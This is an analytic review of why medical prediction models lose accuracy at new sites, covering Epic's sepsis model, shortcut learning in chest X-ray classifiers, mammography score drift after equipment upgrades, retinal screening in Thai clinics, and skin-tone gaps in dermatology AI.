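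A higher sepsis rate would not lower the AUC by itself, as the first section explained, so hospitals with a lot of sepsis probably differ in other ways too. Patients with cancer or several chronic illnesses often have abnormal blood results and vital signs even without sepsis, which makes it harder to tell who has it. If this explains the lower AUC, much of the loss at hospitals A and B is due to case mix, but the published figures do not include the model-based benchmark that would confirm or rule this out.

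Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two Michigan studies and got a pooled AUC of 0.65. The confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, lies entirely below Epic's range. Their review covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, but only three concern the sepsis model, and Lyons and colleagues supplied 87% of the patients in those three. For Kamran and colleagues' study, the reviewers used the AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before the onset of sepsis, not the 0.87 for the whole stay. The pooled figure therefore describes how well version 1 predicted sepsis across two hospital networks, and it is a poor guide to any one hospital in them.

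Another Epic tool, the deterioration index, performed almost as well as in Epic's own tests, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. It predicts an emergency transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward, and the results may agree partly because both events have a clear date. The end-of-life index also predicts a clear outcome, but its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Two of the three studies of that tool included only cancer patients and reported 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered people aged 65 or over in general and reported 0.82, so case mix probably explains some of the drop.

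### Version 2

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and revised the predictors. To decide which patients in the training data had sepsis, Epic stopped relying on billing codes and used Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of a suspected infection (orders for a culture and antibiotics) and new organ damage. Hospitals could now retrain the model on their own records, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters.

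Andrew Wong, first author of the 2021 Michigan test, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

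| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Correct alarms | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

These AUCs are in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2. The old model ran silently on the same encounters and reached 0.65 to 0.84, with 7% to 14% of its alarms correct. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. It also depended much less on doctors having already ordered tests or treatment. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), version 2's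 AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

The hospitals needed different alarm thresholds, a problem that the AUC does not show. A score of 20 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at any of the other three. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed more than the intended 40% of its sepsis cases. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would have had more false alarms. The scores are not probabilities of sepsis, and local training did not put them on a common scale, so each hospital has to set its threshold from its own records.

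The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

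Wong and colleagues suggest the model does better on people who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it in hospital. The results fit this, since Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUCs and the largest shares of cases that began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated conditions.

### How much of the gain came from local training

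The four-system study cannot show that local training caused the whole improvement. Epic changed the algorithm, the predictors and the outcome at the same time, and none of the four systems tested the new model without retraining it.

The comparison also favoured version 2 in two ways. Wong and colleagues judged both models by Sepsis-3, a definition Epic had used to train only version 2, and doctors saw only version 2's alarms. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case, which makes the alarm look correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

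*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Epic's standard version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the locally trained models. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of cases and 14.5% of its alarms were correct. The new algorithm, predictors and outcome, rather than local training, may therefore account for most of the gain. However, the comparison is between different hospitals with somewhat different scoring rules, and the study is a preprint. Measuring the effect of local training directly would require running the standard and retrained models on the same patients.

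### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues show how much the definition of sepsis alone can change a result. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. They then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters, so its scores could not influence the doctors. They checked the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

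| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

If a hospital switched its definition of sepsis from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event, the model's discrimination would fall by a fifth, even though the model and patients stayed the same. That is more than the typical cardiovascular model loses on new patients.

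The model had its highest AUC on SEP-1 even though it was trained on Sepsis-3, possibly because SEP-1 dates the onset of sepsis later than the other definitions do, which gives the model more hours of measurements. But at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, 6.8% of alarms were correct under SEP-1, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 criteria.

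Case mix affects the AUC just as much. About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters.

The two Michigan results are hard to compare because they cover different groups of patients. The 2021 study found 0.63 for version 1 among admitted patients, while the 2026 study found 0.82 for version 2 in a group that included emergency patients who went home. Some of the apparent improvement comes from adding these easier cases. It is fairer to compare the two versions on the same encounters, where version 1 reached as high as 0.84 at one site.

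Dutta and colleagues also looked at predictions made before doctors acted. Excluding predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC under Sepsis-3. This is only limited reassurance, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates onset to one of those same orders, which left little to exclude. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but the evidence from Mass General Brigham is weaker than that from the other four systems, where the figures were 0.80 to 0.90.

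### One score per patient or one every 15 minutes

Most of these AUCs use a single score for each stay, usually the highest. On a ward, the model keeps producing new scores, any of which can trigger an alarm. Tuttle and colleagues argue that using one score per stay makes a model look better than it is. In their own patient-level analysis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest from the entire stay for everyone else. False alarms more than eight hours before onset therefore did not count against the model. The model also had little time to raise false alarms for patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours.

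For their second analysis, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUC for each hour and averaged the results. The AUC was 0.62, down from 0.86 in the first analysis, even though the patients and model were the same. About 4% of alarms were correct.

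Hospitals often silence an alarm for several hours after it sounds so that staff get fewer repeat alarms. When alarms were silenced for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the silencing then suppresses the alarm that would have sounded shortly before onset.

Other researchers who scored individual predictions found much higher AUCs. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Local training may explain part of the difference, and the averaging probably matters too. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also most likely to pass the threshold soon after admission. This coincidence raises the AUC when all hours are pooled, but not when each patient is compared only with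 others at the same point in their stay. Even in the pooled results for sepsis within 12 hours, staff in the four systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case.

### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, kept a high AUC in another state without local retraining. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements in sequence and carries information forward from one hour to the next. Duke built it on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio during 2020 and 2021, a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

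The results show no sign of a loss, but the size of any change is unclear because the paper gives several figures for Duke itself. It reports AUCs of 0.882 on an internal test and 0.943 on later patients, but elsewhere gives the original result as 0.83. The study was also retrospective, and it was not independent because most of the researchers worked at Duke or at a company called Cohere Med.

The test conditions also favoured Sepsis Watch. Valan and colleagues kept Duke's definition of sepsis, which removed one of the main causes of the Epic model's apparent performance loss. They studied people arriving at emergency departments and looked only at the first 36 hours, and Epic's version 2 also performs best on such patients. At a sensitivity of 60%, 16% to 24% of Sepsis Watch's alarms were correct, against 13% to 26% for version 2 in its four health systems. The department with the AUC of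 0.960 had the lowest share of correct alarms, probably because sepsis was rarer there. The published figures therefore do not show that Sepsis Watch is the better model, and Valan and colleagues could not test both models on the same patients because they did not have access to Epic's.

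## Why do imaging models fail on another hospital's images?

The radiology reviews show how much performance imaging models tend to lose at a new hospital, but they do not explain why. A chest X-ray shows the patient's lungs but also carries traces of the machine that took it, the software that processed it and the ward the patient came from. A network trained to find disease can learn to rely on those traces. It can also give the same patient a different score when the machine or its software changes. A model with neither problem can still fail if the clinic cannot supply images that the model can read.

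### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed that pooling data from two hospitals is enough to create one. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

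| AUC by training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two rows compare an imported model with one trained locally, which is the comparison hospitals most need and seldom get. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network scored 0.695 and the local network 0.802, so the imported network had about a third less discrimination above chance (0.5). At NIH, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717 and the local network 0.750, a difference of about an eighth. The Mount Sinai network's drop from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH looks worse, but even the NIH network did only moderately well on NIH patients.

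The third row contains an oddity. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.733 at one and 0.805 at the other, yet 0.931 on the two together. The pooled test also compares patients from different hospitals, and for those pairs the hospital itself is a strong clue. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the X-rays without it did. Consider a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, with ties counting half:

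AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the lungs entirely, and measured 0.861.

A network can use the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

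The pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 in the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, a loss of over a quarter of its discrimination above chance. Most of this apparent fall came from an advantage that the network had only in the pooled test. Its AUC in Indiana was no lower than its AUC within either of its own hospitals. A doctor at Mount Sinai who used the network on her own patients would not have seen 0.931 either, since all of them came from the same hospital.

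With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 28% of the images the model flagged in the pooled test were pneumonia cases, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Pneumonia was rarer in Indiana, which alone would have cut the figure to about 3%. The rest of the drop came from the model flagging a larger share of the images without pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the shortcut does harm elsewhere by creating it on purpose. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate across the sets while holding the overall rate at 5%.

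| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on the internal test. Its AUC in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641, which suggests that it had learned less about lungs. But only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the lower AUC (0.55 to 0.73) overlaps the one for the higher. The evidence for the misleading internal gain is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the loss in Indiana.

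Training on images from a single hospital would not remove the problem. A network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

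The labels probably contributed too. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the 34.2% may therefore reflect how radiologists there write reports.

### Shortcuts that an outside test can miss

COVID-19 detectors had the same weakness in a more extreme form. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. They blame the way developers gathered the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If the COVID-19 images in a dataset come from one source and the comparison images from another, any difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis. It is as if one of Zech's hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 100% and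 the other 0%.

According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the researchers used two kinds of tool to locate the cues. Explainable-AI techniques estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, can redraw a negative X-ray to look like a positive one, and the parts they change show how the two groups differ in the data. The cues were mostly outside the lungs. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists them as left and right markers, written annotations and image borders.

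DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on external data does not prove that a model relies on signs of disease. A cue present at both hospitals still works at both. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube. A network that learned to find tubes could pass external validation and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

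Checking a dataset for shortcuts before training a model on it is therefore useful. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method detects only the cues that researchers test for, so a dataset that passes may still contain other shortcuts.

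### The same ranking with higher scores

A model may use the right part of the image and still fail because its scores have shifted. For example, a breast-screening model might recall women for further tests if they score 0.29 or more. If an update to the X-ray machine makes the images slightly sharper and this raises every score, the unchanged model will recall more women.

| Woman | Score before | Score after | Recalled before | Recalled after |
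|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.11 | No | No |
| B | 0.18 | 0.31 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.27 | 0.43 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.45 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| E (has cancer) | 0.80 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |

The update leaves the five women in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged, but the number recalled doubles from two to four. In general, an update that turns each score s into g(s), where g is an increasing function, keeps patients in the same order. Here, keeping the threshold at t after the update recalls the same women as a lower threshold, g⁻¹(t), would have before it. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the increase in recalls.

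Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial AI product made by the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women who had attended routine screening in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Mia's AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had evaluated Mia on several makes of mammography machine, including in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), but not on the model used in Aberdeen.

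Kheiron then used some of the local data to set a threshold of 0.2938, which exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each of four machines, when that machine's software was upgraded from version 1.7 to 1.8. The monthly rate rose from 8.3–13.2% before the upgrade to 23.8–38.6% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the recall rate of the first radiologist or other human reader stayed in much the same range, at 3.8–6.9% before and 2.5–7.9% after. A change in the women attending would be unlikely to coincide with each machine's upgrade, so the new software is by far the more likely cause.

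The remedy was to set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. These thresholds were meant to keep the recall rate steady, so a woman who scored about 0.27 on the old software would have scored roughly 0.43 on the new. The table below gives the results for the 45,444 women whose data were not used to set the new thresholds.

| Per 1,000 women | Recalled | Cancers among them | Share of recalls with cancer |
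|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's threshold | 483 | 6.6 | 1.4% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 130 | 6.1 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 54 | 5.7 | 10.7% |

The new thresholds prevented recalls for about 350 in every 1,000 women, but led to about one missed cancer in every 2,000 women. This shift produced false alarms, which staff would have noticed within days. A shift towards lower scores would have produced missed cancers, which can take years to discover.

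### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

Resetting a threshold in the usual way requires patients with confirmed diagnoses, and a clinic that has just changed its machine has none. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that uses only the scores. Some of them worked at Kheiron, though they tested it on a research network of their own. It has three steps:

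1. Collect the model's scores for patients on the old machine and on the new one, and work out the percentile of each score within its own group.
2. Match the two sets by percentile. If 90% of patients fall below 0.30 on the old machine and 90% fall below 0.45 on the new one, then 0.45 on the new machine becomes 0.30.
3. Convert every new score in this way, and keep the old threshold.

Written as a formula, the corrected score is F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)), where F(s) is the share of patients with a score of s or lower.

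The researchers set a threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on images from Hologic machines, then applied it to images from three other manufacturers. They measured the result with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, the index was 0.30 without the correction and 0.65 with it. On Siemens and GE machines, it was about 0.60 and 0.64 respectively, with or without the correction. Sensitivity and specificity were no longer equal on those machines either, but the rise in one largely offset the fall in the other. The correction restored the intended balance on all three manufacturers' machines. It did the same for a second network on microscope slides with unfamiliar stains, from the Camelyon17 benchmark. Fitting the correction took images from only 250 women, which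 a busy screening site can collect in days.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the disease is about as common among the new patients as among the old, because it forces the new scores into the old distribution. If a clinic began to see twice as many cancers, the scores should rise, but the correction would push them back down. The method also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it cannot restore an AUC that has fallen.

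It can be hard to tell whether a model fails because the patients differ or because the images do. *The silent trial* (2022) reports that a kidney-imaging model's performance dropped steeply when researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors the results. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks rather than 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same preparation. When the researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the AUC improved only slightly and the other measures did not change. This suggests that the images caused the drop, but does not prove it, because a model can make poor use of the right information.

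### Newer trials in breast screening

A similar shift affected Google's mammography model in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the model on stored mammograms from 115,973 women in five British screening services. Of all cancers found within 39 months, the model detected 54% and the first human reader detected 44%. Their specificities were 94.3% and 95.2%, respectively. The researchers then ran the model silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in two of those services.

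The AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. But at the threshold chosen from the older data, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

The older data came mostly from 2016, and newer machines had come into use by the time the trial began in late 2023. In the stored mammograms, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. The Aberdeen machines were also Selenia Dimensions, and Mia's maker had likewise calibrated it on the Lorad Selenia. Two products from unrelated companies therefore recalled too many women on the same newer machine. Equipment is probably only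 part of the explanation in London, because the human readers had also changed their habits since 2016 and the share of women with cancer varied during the trial.

The Aberdeen researchers who had found the software problem were cautious when they put a newer version of Mia into live use in 2023. The site made no changes to the hardware or software of its mammography machines during the seven-month trial, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Two human readers examined each mammogram as usual. If they cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged, further readers looked again. This happened to 1,345 of 10,889 women. The further readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found, an increase of 10.4%.

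Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, against 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to chance or to a change in the machines' software before the trial. Kheiron had advised recalibrating the model first, but there was no time. The trial's result is what one would expect if equipment caused the earlier jumps, but the trial had no period of normal upgrades for comparison. A screening service also cannot freeze its machines for long. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) notes that makers regularly update their models too, and freezing the machines would not protect against those changes.

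### Patients the model never scores

In Thailand, the difficulty was getting usable images to a Google model that checked for eye damage from diabetes. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can prevent much of the harm if they find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups, made a first assessment and sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take ten weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 clinics began using the model, which could produce a result in minutes.

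There was good reason to try it. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to judge the photographs, and Google had already tested an algorithm with specialist-level accuracy on 25,326 gradable images, meaning ones clear enough to assess, from the national screening programme. That test did not measure how the algorithm would perform for patients whose photographs are too dark or blurred.

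Over eight months, the researchers visited clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they observed and interviewed nurses (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The model accepted only images above a set standard of quality, which the clinics often could not meet. Poor lighting led to rejected photographs, which frustrated the nurses, and slow internet connections delayed screening or forced patients to come back another day (NZ Optics, *adding a human perspective to ai*). There was also concern about how much time, money and travel the process might require of patients.

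Such rejections can lower a programme's sensitivity or add many referrals, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have disease that threatens their sight, and that the model rejects one photograph in five regardless of who is ill. If its sensitivity on the rest is 91% and its specificity 95%, it finds about 73 of the 100 patients with disease and raises 36 false alarms. If the clinic does nothing about the rejected photographs, the programme's sensitivity is 73%. If it refers everyone with a rejected photograph to a specialist, the programme reaches 93 of the 100, but referrals rise from 109 to 309. The model is the same in both cases, and a standard internal test would report its sensitivity as 91%.

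A later prospective study in Thailand confirmed that accuracy was not the problem. The model detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. A panel of three American retina specialists decided the correct answers. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment on the study, argues that the study's more valuable lessons concern the delivery of care. It lists open questions, including whether instant results make patients more likely to attend their referral and whether the model saves work for human graders.

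Well-equipped health systems also lose patients before a model can assess them. In the Aberdeen trial, an old coding error ended a session whenever the mammography machine's operator had been inactive for 30 minutes, and the images of 4,992 women never reached Mia. The product's own rules excluded another 1,260 examinations. Mia assessed 63% of the 17,421 women who came for screening, and the 10.4% increase in detected cancers applies only to those women. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues interviewed nine screening services and found that eight still managed image reading with paper forms, which models cannot use.

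The largest of these field studies, and one of the most encouraging, is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), which followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists working with a model detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). However, the radiologists chose when to use the model, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the result. The figures also describe radiologists and model together. If the model's scores had drifted upwards, the radiologists could have dismissed the extra alarms, which would have taken them time but left the recall rate unchanged.

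## For which people do models do worse than promised?

A model can fail a group of people either because its users apply it to a population it was not built on, or because it performed poorly for the group from the start and a good average hid the problem. As an example of the first, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that an algorithm trained mainly on images of East Asian skin did poorly on the skin lesions of White American patients. An internal test that reports one figure for everyone will miss the second problem.

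Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients, a tenth of whom belong to group B.

| | Patients | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Group B | 100 | 70 | 70.0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

If a model makes 50 errors in a test of 1,000 people, the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 95%, even if 30 of those errors fall on the 100 people in group B. The model is then right for 70% of group B and about 98% of everyone else. If a clinic where half the patients belong to group B buys the model, its accuracy there will be about 84%, even though it does as well on each group as before. A gap that nobody noticed at the first site therefore looks like a loss at the second. Detecting the gap early requires testing enough members of group B. With 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 61%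 to 79%. With 20, it would run from about 50% to 90%.

### Dark skin or unfamiliar disease

Skin-cancer classifiers have shown both problems at once. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. They grouped the patients in this collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), by Fitzpatrick type, a scale from I for the lightest skin to VI for the darkest. They tested three algorithms that classify lesions as malignant or benign: ModelDerm, an existing online tool, and two that the team trained on older image collections.

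| AUC | Original test | All DDI images | Light skin (I–II) | Dark skin (V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The three algorithms lost between 60% and 84% of their discrimination above chance, compared with roughly 13% for the typical radiology model. All three did worse on dark skin than on light skin, although the confidence intervals overlap in each case.

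Skin tone cannot explain most of the fall, because the highest AUC on light skin was only 0.72. The DDI lesions are hard cases, since a doctor had found each one suspicious enough to biopsy, and some are diseases that were rare or absent in the algorithms' training data. HAM 10000 was also trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, while the DDI images are ordinary clinic photographs.

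Rare diseases complicate the comparison between light and dark skin as well. The researchers matched the two groups by diagnosis, age and sex where they could, but 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When the researchers left out all uncommon diseases, ModelDerm no longer did worse on dark skin (its AUC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), but DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62) still did. Only 16 cancers on dark skin remained, too few for a firm conclusion.

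Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs showed a similar pattern. Their combined AUC was 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin, but 0.80 and 0.81 when uncommon diseases were excluded. Developers often use such judgements as training labels, so a model can reproduce the dermatologists' errors.

The gaps in sensitivity were wider. At the thresholds from the original tests, ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. On dark skin, DeepDerm flagged a larger share of the benign lesions (32%) than of the malignant ones. HAM 10000 had the best AUC of the three but classified nearly every lesion as benign, so it detected 6% of all cancers. As with the mammography models, a threshold chosen on one set of images did not work well on another.

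Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the algorithms, continuing their training on part of the DDI images, and tested them on the rest. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and HAM 10000's reached 0.74 and 0.77. The gap between light and dark skin was gone, and on dark skin both algorithms had regained more than half of the AUC they had lost since their original tests. Three training methods designed to protect badly served groups did not close DeepDerm's gap when the researchers applied them to the old training data. Fine-tuning on the new images closed the gap, but it also adapted the algorithms to Stanford's cameras and to rarer diseases, so the gain does not show how much skin tone alone had mattered. It also does not show how the fine-tuned algorithms would do at another clinic.

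Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. They kept four trained networks fixed and fitted a simple classifier to the features each one extracts from an image. They measured the classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the share of images it gets right in each category, averaged across categories. With a network trained on skin cancer, the classifier scored 0.62 on cancer images and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions, such as rashes and infections, where guessing would score about 0.14. On DDI, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four networks, and the darkest group did not always score lowest.

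Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar disease matters more than skin tone. Their figures support this conclusion but probably exaggerate both effects. The collection of other conditions seems difficult for any network, since the best of the four scored 0.36 on it. With only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, chance alone would produce a gap between the best and worst groups, because that gap can never be negative.

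The best evidence from a system in use is consistent with them. According to Kunwor and colleagues, Rikhye and colleagues (2025) found that the errors of a commercial teledermatology system varied more with the type of skin condition than with patients' demographics. An app described in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* was right in 17% of cases on the darkest skin, compared with a reported 69.9% on lighter skin. Its accuracy on the darkest skin also varied by disease, from 80% for dermatitis to 0% for fungal infections.

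Skin tone still seems to have some effect on performance. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. The gap between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone apps (0.81) was similar. The Fitzpatrick scale is a rough tool for such comparisons. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it.

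### Who gets a false all-clear

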